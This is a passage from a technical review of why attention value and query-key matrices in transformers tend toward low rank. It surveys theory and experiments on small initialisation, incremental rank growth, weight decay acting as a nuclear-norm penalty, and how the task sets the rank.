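dW_V/dt = (W₁ᵀ w₂) vᵀ

The row vᵀ never changes, so adding up the steps gives

W_V(t) = W_V(0) + b(t) vᵀ

where b(t) is the running total of W₁ᵀ w₂. In the value-softmax model the task fixed the output direction of the change, and here the data fix its input direction. As before, W_V approaches rank one only if this rank-one change outgrows the random start.

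Theorem 1 shows that it does. Chen and Luo define an energy

E = w₂ᵀ W₁ W_V v

which measures how strongly the model responds to an input along v. The growth rate of each factor depends on the product of the other two, so growth accelerates. They prove that dE/dt ≥ 3E^(4/3), and it follows that, if E starts above zero,

E(t) ≥ 1 / (E(0)^(−1/3) − t)³

The right-hand side becomes infinite at t = E(0)^(−1/3), so the energy must blow up by then. If the energy starts at 0.001, it blows up by time 10. In the simplest case, each factor is a single number w, and dw/dt = w². The solution, w = w₀/(1 − w₀t), blows up at time 1/w₀. In unscaled time, the blow-up time is proportional to 1/ε, so weights that start ten times smaller take ten times as long to grow large.

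About half of all random starts have negative energy, because the untrained model's outputs happen to be biased toward the wrong answers. The weights then shrink at first. In principle they could keep shrinking forever, but Chen and Luo prove that this has probability zero. Real weights don't become infinite, because the approximation fails once f is no longer small. In practice, Theorem 1 means that the weights move away from zero during training, and that W_V grows along v as they do.

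In the approximate equations, this is already enough to make the stable rank of W_V tend to one. The part of W_V(0) that acts on directions perpendicular to v never changes. Meanwhile, conservation laws like the one in Ji and Telgarsky's proof tie the size of W_V v to the sizes of W₁ and w₂, so all three grow without limit together.

Theorem 2 gives the stronger result that W_V condenses onto v, so no row keeps its random starting direction. (In Chen and Luo's notation, these rows are columns.) The theorem assumes a "condensation condition", which requires every coordinate of W_V v and of w₂ to be growing in size already. The rows of W₁, after sign changes where necessary, must also lie within 90 degrees of one another, and so must its columns.

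Chen and Luo prove that this condition persists once it holds, but they rely on an experiment for the claim that training brings it about. Random weights in a wide network hardly ever satisfy it, since each coordinate is about as likely to start out shrinking as growing.

How close W_V gets to rank one before the approximation fails depends on the size of its random initial weights. For inputs of ordinary size, the loss begins to fall noticeably when the learned part b vᵀ reaches a size of about one. The squared initial weights sum to about ε²d², so by this rough estimate the stable rank is close to one at that point only if ε is well below 1/d. A common choice of ε is about 1/√d, which for a width of 640 is 25 times as large as 1/d.

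### Queries and keys follow later

Once W_V and the feedforward weights have grown, the loss levels off, with W_Q and W_K still close to their starting size. Theorem 3 covers this plateau. Chen and Luo assume that W_V, W₁ and w₂ have almost stopped moving. To leading order, the query and key matrices then obey

dW_Q/dt = W_K Fᵀ and dW_K/dt = W_Q F

where F is a fixed matrix that depends on the data and on the trained W_V, W₁ and w₂. Along a singular direction of F with singular value λ, queries and keys grow like exp(λt). Suppose the two largest singular values are 1 and 0.8, and both components start at the same size. The weaker component is 14% as large as the stronger one at t = 10, and 2% as large at t = 20. Divided by their norms, W_Q and W_K tend to rank one, unless several singular values tie for the largest.

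Varre and colleagues describe a different order of events, in which scores and values reinforce each other from the start. Their model treats the scores as free parameters. In Chen and Luo's model, the scores come from the product of two tiny matrices, so they hardly change until W_V has aligned with v.

### Experiments with small transformers

Chen and Luo tested the theory on an artificial task with many possible answers. Each sequence has ten tokens representing numbers up to 100, and exactly one of them is an anchor, a number from 1 to 4. The model must output the number that follows the anchor, plus one if the anchor is odd. The network had one layer, one head and a width d of 640, and its embedding and output layers stayed fixed. Chen and Luo trained it without weight decay, using AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The initial weights had a scale of d^(−0.85),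 or about 0.004.

Three quantities were tracked during training: the similarity between the rows of each matrix, the relative change in the matrix's norm, and its effective rank. At first, almost all the change was in W_V and the feedforward weights. Their rows formed blocks, with the rows in each block pointing in similar directions, and their effective rank fell steadily. The loss then reached a long plateau, during which W_Q and W_K changed most and their effective rank dropped sharply. A further stage of training followed.

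Weight decay was zero in this experiment, so it can't have caused the low rank. Chen and Luo describe the result as a low-rank configuration, not as rank one. This is consistent with the task having many answers and the starting scale being about 2.6 times 1/d.

They also checked their assumptions. The share of coordinates and pairs that met the condensation condition came close to 100% within the first 200 steps, although the theorem strictly requires all of them to meet it. For Theorem 3, they compared the singular vectors of W_V and the feedforward matrices at neighbouring time steps, and found similarities very close to one after the first stage. This is weak evidence that the matrices had stopped turning. A vector that turns by one degree per step has a similarity of 0.9998 between steps, but after 90 steps it is perpendicular to its original direction. The flat loss and the small norms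 of W_Q and W_K at the start of the plateau support the assumption better.

For a more realistic test, Chen and Luo trained a two-layer model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to predict the last token of each passage. It had one head per layer, a width of 64 and skip connections, but no layer normalisation, which rescales token vectors to a standard size. Weight decay was again zero, and the weights started at about 0.007, roughly 18 times smaller than 1/√d. In both layers, the rows of W_V and the feedforward matrices lined up first, and W_Q and W_K changed later. They report only row similarities for this model, so how far its effective rank fell is unknown.

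### Why the rank can rise again

The argument for a single direction assumes that the errors don't change. While f is close to zero, every example pulls on the weights with the same strength, so the total pull on the input side of W_V lies along v. As training continues, the examples the model fits well pull less. The remaining errors can point in other directions, and the value matrix can then grow along those too.

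Matrix factorisation is a simple case in which one can solve the equations exactly. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, train a matrix U so that UUᵀ matches a given symmetric target. Suppose UUᵀ starts at a small size α and lines up with the target's singular directions. A direction with singular value σ then stays near zero until a time of about

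(1/2σ) log(1/α)

and quickly rises to its final value, so the largest singular values come first. The table applies their formula to a target with singular values 4, 2 and 1, starting from α = 0.000001.

| Time | Singular values of UUᵀ | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 each | 3.0 |
| 2.7 | 3.99, 0.05, 0.0002 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 4.00, 1.99, 0.02 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 4.00, 2.00, 1.00 | 2.6 |

The effective rank starts at three because the starting values are equal. It drops almost to one, then climbs again as the smaller singular values appear. With α = 0.1, the singular values rise at overlapping times, and the effective rank never falls below about two. Min and Vidal prove that if the target's singular values are distinct and α is small enough, then for each k there is a period when UUᵀ is close to the best rank-k approximation of the target.

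Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues had earlier proved a similar result for a restricted type of transformer in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023). Its query, key, value and output matrices are all diagonal, and gradient flow trains only these matrices, starting from weights of size α. The rank of a diagonal matrix is the number of its nonzero entries. Each diagonal entry of W_O W_V is the product of two trained numbers, which at first grow exponentially at a rate set by the gradient. The fastest-growing entry reaches a noticeable size after a time of order log(1/α), when the others are still negligible. The loss then falls quickly to a new plateau, and the remaining entries keep growing until the next one reaches a noticeable size. Each stage adds at most one to the rank of a single head's value-output or key-query product. The stages are shorter than the time of order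 1/ε in Chen and Luo's model because each entry depends on two small factors instead of three.

The proof requires the weights to settle at finite values, so it does not cover the late stage of training in Varre and colleagues' model, where the weights grow without limit under logistic loss and this growth drives them toward rank one.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues also trained ordinary image transformers and GPT-2 with the Adam optimiser, standard initial weights and no weight decay. They measured the stable rank of the change in W_O W_V since the start of training. It rose gradually but stayed low compared with that of the initial weights. The trained weights can still be far from rank one, because they include the random initial weights as well as the change. The stable rank of the change would rise somewhat in almost any run, because the change begins as a single update and later updates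 add to it.

An experiment that rescaled the starting weights of an image transformer is a better test of their role. Smaller starting weights made the one-by-one growth clearer in both the value-output and key-query products, and lowered the final stable rank of the change in the key-query product.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, derive the steps for attention without the softmax. Each training sequence contains pairs (x, y), where y = w·x for a hidden vector w that differs between sequences. The model has to predict y for a final x, and only the other pairs in the sequence reveal w. If every head's key-query product has rank one, the prediction is the sum over heads of

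cᵢ (β·kᵢ)(qᵢ·x)

where β is the average of y times x over the pairs, kᵢ and qᵢ are key and query vectors, and cᵢ is a single number from the value matrix.

With small initial weights, the heads become active one at a time. Each head's key and query vectors line up with one principal direction of the inputs, starting with the direction of greatest variance. Learning a direction of variance λ takes time proportional to 1/λ². In one simulation the variances were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the direction with the smallest variance takes 16 times as long to learn as the one with the largest. For long sequences, the loss at each plateau is the sum of the variances that the model has not yet learned, which gives plateaus at 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for these variances. While a head is still small, its value weight obeys dc/dt = λ²c². Apart from the constant, this equation is the same as the simplest case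 of Chen and Luo's blow-up.

These steps add directions across heads rather than within any one value matrix. The model outputs one number, so only one entry of each head's value matrix matters throughout training. When Zhang and colleagues allowed key-query products of higher rank, a single head could learn several directions. It learned the later ones quickly because its value weight had already grown.

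The steps also depend on the training setup. When Zhang and colleagues trained each key-query product as one matrix, the loss fell in a single abrupt drop instead of several, and simulations with softmax attention showed the same contrast. Larger initial weights shortened the plateaus, and at the largest scale the loss decayed smoothly. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, find that a simplified version of the Muon optimiser trains all the heads at once.

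*Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the rank of a weight matrix falls and then rises. With small initial weights, the rows of a matrix lined up into a few blocks early in training, and the blocks weakened as the matrix developed more directions. This low-rank phase did not appear when the initial weights were at the standard scale.

If small initial weights cause the low rank, rank should dip early in training and then rise. Under the mechanism Varre and colleagues propose, it should decline slowly and keep declining late into training. Measuring the rank of value matrices at many points during a single run could distinguish the two explanations.

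### Beyond the simple model

Chen and Luo say their most significant limitation is that they consider only yes-or-no questions. By a rough extension of their argument, the first stage could still occur with more than two possible answers. With K answers, a matrix with up to K − 1 directions replaces the vector that gave v, and each direction has its own strength g. In the simplest case, a direction's size w starts at w₀, grows as dw/dt = g w², and blows up at time 1/(g w₀). If one direction is twice as strong as the next and both start at the same size, the weaker one has only doubled by the time the stronger one blows up.

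The strongest direction would then dominate at first, provided that the initial weights are small enough and this direction is clearly stronger than the others. This argument is heuristic, but it could explain why the WikiText model, with a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, also condensed. In next-word prediction, the strongest direction probably reflects how common each word is, because that improves every prediction. The first direction a value matrix learns may therefore carry little information about any particular text.

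Layer normalisation is a more serious problem for the theory, because most large transformers use it. If it acts directly on the output of the attention layer, a smaller W_V does not make the input to the next layer smaller, so the count of powers of ε no longer holds. Skip connections also change the count, because they let W_V affect the output through a path that bypasses the feedforward weights. The WikiText model had skip connections and still went through the same stages, but Chen and Luo did not test normalisation. The image transformer that Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained from rescaled weights included normalisation, and smaller initial weights still led to clearer steps. But they measured the change in the weights, so their experiment does not show whether the value matrices themselves came close to rank one.

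## The view that weight decay produces low rank

The previous two explanations don't depend on weight decay. Chen and Luo set it to zero in their experiments, and Varre and colleagues' theorem leaves it out. But developers of large models nearly always use it. Kobayashi and colleagues list GPT-3, Llama 2 and the original vision transformer among the models trained with a weight decay strength of 0.1.

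At every step, weight decay multiplies all the weights by a number slightly below one. This can't lower a matrix's rank by itself, since multiplying a matrix by a nonzero number leaves its rank unchanged. Kobayashi and colleagues argue that attention is different because a head uses W_O and W_V only as a product. Shrinking both factors amounts to penalising the nuclear norm of the product, which is the sum of its singular values, and training under that penalty removes the weaker directions.

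The weight decay argument explains low rank well, but it predicts rank one only under unusual conditions. Later measurements on larger models also showed that ordinary amounts of weight decay have little effect on the value-output product.

### From two shrinking factors to the nuclear norm

Write the value-output product as W = ABᵀ, where A is W_O and B is the transpose of W_V. In plain gradient descent, weight decay of strength λ has the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss, which becomes

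L(ABᵀ) + (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

Here ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. The first term depends only on the product, but the penalty also depends on how the product is split into factors. Suppose A and B are single numbers whose product is 4. If they are 8 and 0.5, half the sum of their squares is about 32.1. If both are 2, it is 4. No split gives less than 4, because ½(a² + b²) is never smaller than |ab|.

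For matrices, the nuclear norm ‖W‖_* takes the place of |ab|. In matrix form, the singular value decomposition is W = USVᵀ, with the singular values on the diagonal of S. (V here is a matrix of singular vectors, not of value vectors.) The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, so

‖W‖_* = trace(S) = trace(UᵀA BᵀV) ≤ ‖UᵀA‖ ‖VᵀB‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖B‖ ≤ ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²)

The second trace adds up the products of matching entries in UᵀA and VᵀB, so the first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors, so multiplying by Uᵀ or Vᵀ can't make a matrix larger. The last uses the inequality for numbers again. The weight decay penalty is therefore at least λ‖W‖_*, with equality if the factors split the product evenly.

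### How training balances the factors

Researchers who study matrix completion, the problem of filling in a partly known table, had used this inequality for years. Kobayashi and colleagues show that the two sides soon become equal when attention layers are trained.

Let G = −∂L/∂W, the direction in which the product should change to lower the loss fastest. At a stationary point, where the gradient of the full loss is zero,

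λA = GB and λB = GᵀA

Multiplying the first equation by Aᵀ on the left gives λAᵀA = AᵀGB. Transposing the second and multiplying by B on the right gives λBᵀB = AᵀGB. The right-hand sides are equal, so

AᵀA = BᵀB

In a head, this means that W_OᵀW_O = W_V W_Vᵀ. It follows that

WWᵀ = A BᵀB Aᵀ = (AAᵀ)²

The singular values of W are therefore the eigenvalues of AAᵀ, whose sum is ‖A‖². The balance condition also makes ‖B‖² equal to ‖A‖², so half their sum is the nuclear norm of W. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that the local minima of the two penalised losses also correspond if the rank of W is limited to at most the head dimension. Wang and Jacot had proved a similar result in 2023 without that limit.

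Training doesn't have to reach a stationary point for this to matter. Under gradient flow, the factors obey

dA/dt = GB − λA and dB/dt = GᵀA − λB

Working out the derivatives of AᵀA and BᵀB and subtracting one from the other cancels every term that contains G, which leaves

d/dt (AᵀA − BᵀB) = −2λ(AᵀA − BᵀB)

The imbalance shrinks like exp(−2λt) for any differentiable loss and any data. If λ is zero, it stays constant, which is the conservation law in Ji and Telgarsky's proof. Kobayashi and colleagues also bound the gap between the two penalties by the square root of the imbalance times a measure of the factors' size, so the gap closes at least as fast as exp(−λt) as long as the weights stay bounded. This rate matters because developers usually stop training a language model well before it converges, and an effect that appeared only at convergence would have little bearing on real models.

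### Which directions survive

The equations also show why a product loses rank when a single matrix doesn't. Suppose the factors are balanced and the singular directions stay fixed. Let w be one of the singular values, and let g be the component of G along its direction. Then

product of two matrices: dw/dt = 2w(g − λ)

single matrix: dw/dt = g − λw

In both a product and a single matrix, weight decay alone shrinks all the singular values in the same proportion. In a product, growth is also proportional to w, so a small singular value grows slowly, and it shrinks toward zero if g stays below λ. In a single matrix, the growth term doesn't depend on w, so even a weak but steady gradient keeps the singular value above zero.

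Kobayashi and colleagues illustrate this with the loss ½‖ABᵀ − D‖², where D is a diagonal matrix with singular values 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. For a target singular value s, g equals s − w. Setting dw/dt to zero gives w = s − λ if s is greater than λ, and w = 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.4, the product's singular values are therefore 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0. (The paper's simulation caption omits the ½ from the loss, but the threshold it gives is correct only with the ½.) Weight decay on a single matrix would instead divide every singular value by 1 + λ.

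| Decay λ | Product of two matrices | Stable rank | Single matrix | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 2.2 | 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0 | 1.9 | 0.83, 0.67, 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | 2.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 | 1.6 | 0.71, 0.57, 0.43, 0.29, 0.14 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.56, 0.44, 0.33, 0.22, 0.11 | 2.2 |

In this example, the matrix reaches rank one only if λ is at least 0.8 and less than 1, which also reduces the strength of the one surviving direction by at least 80%. More generally, with this loss, λ must lie between the target's two largest singular values to produce rank one, and the surviving singular value is at most the difference between them. So weight decay produces rank one if one direction of the target is much stronger than the rest, or if decay shrinks the whole matrix almost to zero.

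With other losses, G at a stationary point has a singular value of exactly λ along every direction that the product keeps. If the product's rank is below the head dimension, training will add another direction whenever doing so lowers the loss at a rate above λ. A language model has many kinds of information to copy from one token to another, so we should expect moderate decay to leave many directions in place.

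*Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) restates the equivalence between weight decay on two factors and the nuclear norm of their product, and plots effective rank against the strength of decay. It calls the resulting drop in rank a "rank collapse phase transition". The diagonal example shows a simple version of such a transition, with a separate threshold for each direction.

### Decay also erases the random start

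Weight decay can lower rank in another way, which doesn't depend on having two factors. In the value-softmax model, V was slow to approach rank one because the random matrix V(0) never went away. Adding weight decay to Varre and colleagues' equation gives

dV/dt = r sᵀ − λV

The error vector r still points along β*, so the solution is

V(t) = exp(−λt) V(0) + β* c(t)ᵀ

where c(t) is now a running total that gives less weight to older contributions. With λ = 0.1, less than 0.005% of V(0) remains after 100 units of time, while the learned part settles at a finite size. Varre and colleagues do not derive this result, but it follows directly from their equation. With decay, the effective rank of V approaches one exponentially fast. The direction still comes from the task, and decay only removes what was hiding it.

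Kuzborskij and Abbasi-Yadkori (2026), in *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks*, prove a related result for deep linear networks that output a single number. At a stationary point, each weight matrix equals the negative gradient of the loss divided by the weight decay strength λ, with no leftover term from the starting weights. Because there is only one output, each example's gradient for a given layer is a column times a row, and only the row varies between examples. The sum of these gradients is also one column times one row, so every weight matrix has rank exactly one. This holds for any data and any positive λ, but as in Ji and Telgarsky's theorem, the network is limited to one direction because it has a single output.

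For nonlinear networks, their 2025 preprint gives a weaker result, a lower bound on the average ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its overall size ‖W‖. This ratio is one for a rank-one matrix. (The preprint defines stable rank as the inverse of this ratio, without the squares used in the usual definition.) The bound rises with λ, but it can be too loose to be useful. With three layers and a decay of 0.0001, as in some of their experiments, it guarantees an average ratio of only 0.003. The matrices in those experiments have rank at most 100, so their ratios could not fall below 0.1 anyway.

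Galanti, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks*, cover a much wider range of architectures by counting recent training steps. Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022) give the details in an earlier version, *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*. Each step multiplies the old weights by 1 − ηλ and adds a gradient. The gradient from one example has rank at most m, where m is the number of vectors that the matrix multiplies for that example. For a value matrix, m is the number of tokens. A batch of b examples therefore adds at most mb to the rank. After enough steps, the old weights have shrunk to a negligible share, and what remains is a sum of recent gradients. If the weights settle at a steady size, the matrix, divided by its norm, ends up within ε of a matrix whose rank is at most about

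m b ln(2/ε) / (ηλ)

This formula covers self-attention, but its bound is too large to limit rank in a language model. With a batch of 128 texts of 756 tokens each, a step size of 0.001, a decay of 0.1 and an error ε of 1%, the bound is about five billion for a head whose rank can't exceed 64. Galanti and colleagues acknowledge that the bound isn't necessarily small. In their main experiments, stronger decay, larger steps and smaller batches all lowered the rank, but those experiments used ResNet-18, an image network without attention.

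They also conclude that weight decay is essential for the low-rank bias, which seems to conflict with Chen and Luo's finding of low rank without any decay. The initial weights probably explain the difference. Initial weights of ordinary size keep the rank of the full matrix high unless something shrinks them. Chen and Luo avoided this by starting with very small weights.

### Experiments with attention layers

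Kobayashi and colleagues tested whether their theory holds under the training methods people actually use, which differ from the theory's setting mainly in the optimiser. AdamW divides each gradient entry by a running estimate of its typical size, plus a small constant ε, but applies weight decay without this division. Under simplifying assumptions, its stationary points match those of a loss with an ordinary L2 penalty of strength λε, where λ is the weight decay setting. In their language-model runs, ε was 10⁻⁸, so a decay of 0.1 would correspond to a penalty of one billionth. But this calculation assumes that the gradients have almost vanished. Random batches keep real gradients far larger than ε, so it is a poor guide to how strongly decay acts in practice.

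The first experiment used associative recall. Each sequence contained 20 pairs of tokens followed by the first token of one of the pairs, and the model had to output that token's partner. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer without feedforward blocks and gave 5% of the examples random answers. They varied the weight decay on the attention weights and kept it at 0.1 elsewhere. Stronger decay lowered the pseudo rank of the value-output product and balanced the factors faster. The gap between the two penalties closed as predicted, although the proof of exponential convergence doesn't cover AdamW exactly.

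They then trained language models with 125 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text, with GPT-3's architecture and training schedule, again varying only the decay on attention. The pseudo ranks of both the value-output and key-query products fell as decay increased, in each of the three layers for which they show results. They found the same pattern, averaged over all heads and layers, in a vision transformer trained for 24 hours on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. In both kinds of model, a decay of 0.1 gave a noticeably lower pseudo rank than no decay.

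These experiments are good evidence that weight decay lowers rank, because nothing else changed between runs. They are much weaker evidence that it pushes matrices toward rank one, since pseudo rank can fall a lot while many directions of similar strength remain.

Kobayashi and colleagues looked for signs of the mechanism in the trained weights of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. In the first head of every layer, most rows of W_V had nearly the same length as the matching columns of W_O. Across all heads, half the sum of the squared norms of the two matrices nearly equaled the nuclear norm of their product. They found the same in a published vision transformer.

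This shows that a penalty on the factors would act as a nuclear-norm penalty in these models, but not that it lowered their rank, because balanced factors can have any number of equal singular values. The balance may also come from initialization rather than weight decay. If two random matrices the size of a Llama 2 head's (128 × 4,096) have entries of the same scale, the nuclear norm of their product is already within about 1% of the bound, and gradient flow without decay would preserve whatever balance they started with. The test would be more informative for a model whose two matrices started at clearly different scales.

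*Rank Minimization, Alignment and Weight Decay in Neural Networks* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2024) examined a broader set of models, including image classifiers, speech recognisers and transformer language models. Large singular values grew much faster than small ones, which lowered the effective rank of the weight matrices, and weight decay strengthened this effect. The singular vectors of neighbouring layers aligned only weakly, so rank can fall without the strict alignment that Ji and Telgarsky proved for linear networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports similar experiments in which higher decay reduced rank further, until very high decay shrank the weights to almost zero.

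### Did low rank damage the language models?

Kobayashi and colleagues warn in their abstract that low rank in attention products can damage a language model's performance, but their own results give this little support. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better), for 25 combinations of decay on the attention and feedforward weights. The table shows nine of them.

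| Feedforward decay | Attention decay 0 | Attention decay 0.1 | Attention decay 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

The model with the lowest perplexity had a weight decay of 0.25 on its feedforward weights and 0.1 on its attention weights. Raising the attention decay to 0.25 increased perplexity slightly, to 11.58, which was still lower than the 11.63 with no attention decay. An attention decay of 0.1 gave the lowest perplexity in all five rows of the full table.

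Strong attention decay may do some damage when feedforward decay is weak. In the three rows where feedforward decay is 0.025 or less, perplexity was 0.02 or 0.03 higher with an attention decay of 0.25 than with none. These differences could be noise, since the standard errors are mostly between 0.02 and 0.04. (The number of runs per setting is five in the caption but three in the text.) Feedforward decay mattered more. Raising it from 0 to 0.25, with attention decay held at 0.1, lowered perplexity by 0.40.

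Moderate weight decay on the attention layers helped slightly, and stronger decay undid part of the gain. This small decline may have nothing to do with rank, because decay also changes the size of the weights and how far each step moves them relative to their size. Isolating the effect of rank would require changing rank while holding the other effects of decay fixed.

### Larger models and direct penalties

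*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* revisits the question by measuring rank in models of up to 4 billion parameters. In a model of the OLMo-2 family with about 1.5 billion parameters, a decay of 1.0, ten times the usual strength, roughly halved the pseudo rank of the key-query product, but the value-output product stayed close to full rank. In models of the Llama 2 family, the pseudo rank of the value-output product hardly changed up to a decay of 1.0 but collapsed at higher strengths, along with performance. This collapse resembles the diagonal example, where the rank reaches one only when decay has removed most of the matrix.

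Part of the disagreement with Kobayashi and colleagues about the usual strength of 0.1 may come from what that number means. AdamW multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, so the total amount of decay also depends on the step sizes and the number of steps. From the published settings, one can estimate how much of the random initial weights survives:

| Model | Steps | Decay | Share of initial weights left |
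|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters, the Pile | 103,000 | 0.1 | 0.4% |
| OLMo-2, shorter runs | 14,000 | 0.1 | 73% |
| OLMo-2, shorter runs | 14,000 | 1.0 | 4% |

Weight decay of 0.1 removed nearly all of the random initialization in the smaller model but only about a quarter of it in the shorter OLMo-2 runs. Random initial weights have a flat spectrum, so whatever remains of them keeps the pseudo rank high. But the fully trained OLMo-2 model is also nearly full rank, so short training can't be the whole explanation. The data may also keep many directions in use.

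When a model normalises its queries and keys, the scale of the query and key matrices no longer affects the output. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) shows that ordinary weight decay then changes only the size of these matrices, not their direction. In preliminary experiments on modular addition, a decay rule based on the nuclear norm made their effective rank collapse quickly. Query and key matrices determine which tokens a head attends to, so this result doesn't show whether the value matrices would collapse too.

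*Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) applies a nuclear-norm penalty directly to each weight matrix in language models, so the effect doesn't rely on a second matrix. Each step subtracts about the same amount, ηλ, from every singular value, whereas ordinary decay shrinks them all in proportion to their size. If that amount were 0.01, a singular value of 10 would lose 0.1% of its size and one of 0.1 would lose 10%. The penalty therefore shrinks the weakest directions proportionally the most.

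Spectral decay is a penalty designed to remove weak directions. In a model with 257 million parameters, a spectral decay of 0.7 lowered the average effective rank by a factor of only 2.17 compared with no decay, and raised the validation loss by 1.10%. The average covers feedforward as well as attention matrices, so it doesn't isolate the value weights.

Andriianov and colleagues also compared how far they could compress models after training by discarding small singular values. When they allowed loss to rise by 4%, they could make a 500-million-parameter model 1.89 times smaller after spectral decay, but only 1.14 times smaller after ordinary decay. Cutting matrices down to their effective rank preserved the quality of a model trained with spectral decay, but cutting further sharply reduced it. Even in these models, many directions beyond the first still carried useful information.

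## The view that the task and the data set the rank

Useful directions remained under Andriianov and colleagues' penalty, which suggests a simpler explanation, that a value matrix has as many strong directions as the head needs to pass on. On this view, the matrix would end up with rank one if the head had to copy one number from each token, and with a higher rank if it had to copy fifty, whatever the initial weights or weight decay.

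Researchers have proved versions of this view for two small tasks, one that needs a single direction and one that needs many. But a task only determines which directions must be strong. Unused directions can remain from the random initialization, and training can spread information over more directions than the task requires.

### In-context regression needs one number per token

The clearest example of harmless rank one is in-context linear regression, the task on which Zhang, Singh and colleagues saw heads become active one at a time. The model sees pairs (x, y) with y = w·x for a hidden vector w, and must predict the label w·x_q for a final input x_q. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett study this task using a single attention layer without the softmax in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023). Each token is a vector of d + 1 numbers, the d coordinates of x followed by the label.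 The final token has a zero in place of the label, and the layer writes its prediction there.

Because the prediction is a single coordinate, only the last row of W_O W_V affects it. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett prove that gradient flow converges to

W_O W_V = c × (a matrix with 1 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere)

W_Kᵀ W_Q = (1/c) × (Γ⁻¹, with an added row and column of zeros)

where c is a positive number and Γ is close to the covariance matrix of the inputs when the training prompts are long. The value-output product has rank one, while the key-query product has rank d. With 20-dimensional inputs, the ranks are 1 and 20.

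The trained layer therefore predicts

x_qᵀ Γ⁻¹ × (the average of y times x over the pairs)

Each token supplies only its label, and the attention scores determine how much each label counts. Suppose the two coordinates of x are independent with variances 4 and 1, and w = (1, 2). In a long prompt, the average of y times x is close to (4, 2). Multiplying by Γ⁻¹ divides the first coordinate by 4 and recovers w. This step requires the key-query product to act on both directions, while the value matrix only has to pass on the label.

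The rank-one solution is a global minimum of the loss, so a value matrix of higher rank could not achieve a lower loss in this architecture. The remaining error comes from the limited length of the prompts and shrinks as training and test prompts get longer.

However, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett start W_O W_V with every entry except the bottom right corner at zero, so it has rank one before training begins. Their theorem shows that training keeps this form, but doesn't show that training would reach it from a matrix of higher rank. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, prove a result for a similar regression task that doesn't depend on the initialization. At every global minimum, the layer carries out one step of gradient descent on the pairs in the prompt. If x has at least two coordinates, a short calculation shows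 that the row that produces the prediction must then be zero outside the label's column.

The other d rows have no effect on the loss, so their gradient is zero. If they are initialized randomly, they keep those values and the matrix keeps its full rank, unless weight decay shrinks them. The head would then use one direction, but the singular values of W_O W_V would show many.

### Sparse token selection needs every coordinate

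*Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studies a task that requires the head to copy whole vectors. The input is a sequence of T random vectors of length d, together with a list of q positions. The model must output the average of the vectors at those positions. Each token also carries an encoding of its position, which the queries and keys need but the output should not contain.

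The model is a single softmax attention head. Its value matrix V has d rows and reads both the content of a token and its position encoding. Wang and colleagues train V and the key-query product together by gradient descent, starting from zero and using squared loss averaged over all possible inputs. They prove that, at every step t,

V(t) = α(t) × [I 0]

where I is the d × d identity matrix, which copies the content, and the zeros discard the position encoding. All d singular values equal α(t). The exact, stable and effective ranks are therefore all d from the first step onward. The number α(t) soon gets close to one, and the attention on each listed position rises towards 1/q.

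This outcome differs from the polarisation that Varre and colleagues found because the data differ. Their model is trained on a single input with a single target direction, so a small early advantage for one token can compound. In sparse token selection, the listed positions change with every example and the targets are spread equally across all d directions, so no token or direction has a lasting advantage.

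Starting from zero doesn't produce a single dominant direction either, because the contents have the same variance in every direction, so all d directions grow at the same rate. If the variances were unequal, directions with higher variance would grow faster, but for any fixed attention pattern all of them would approach the same final value.

Wang and colleagues also ran the task with T = 200, q = 3 and d = 5, using fresh random data at each step. The cosine similarity between V and [I 0] rose to nearly one. A rank-one matrix can't have a similarity to that target above 1/√5, or about 0.45, so V did not collapse to rank one. In another run, with d = 20 and randomly initialized weights, a heat map of the trained V shows the identity block, with the other entries close to zero. Training could remove the random initial values because every entry of V affects the output in this task, which is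 not true in the regression task.

These results are good evidence that joint training doesn't have to push a value matrix below the rank the task requires. They can't show whether the rank of a larger matrix would stop there, because V has only d rows and so its rank can't exceed d.

### Memories for many associations

A value-output product can also store facts. In the simplest design, each input token has a vector eᵢ, its correct answer has a vector uᵢ, and the matrix is a sum of N rank-one terms:

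W = u₁e₁ᵀ + u₂e₂ᵀ + … + u_N e_Nᵀ

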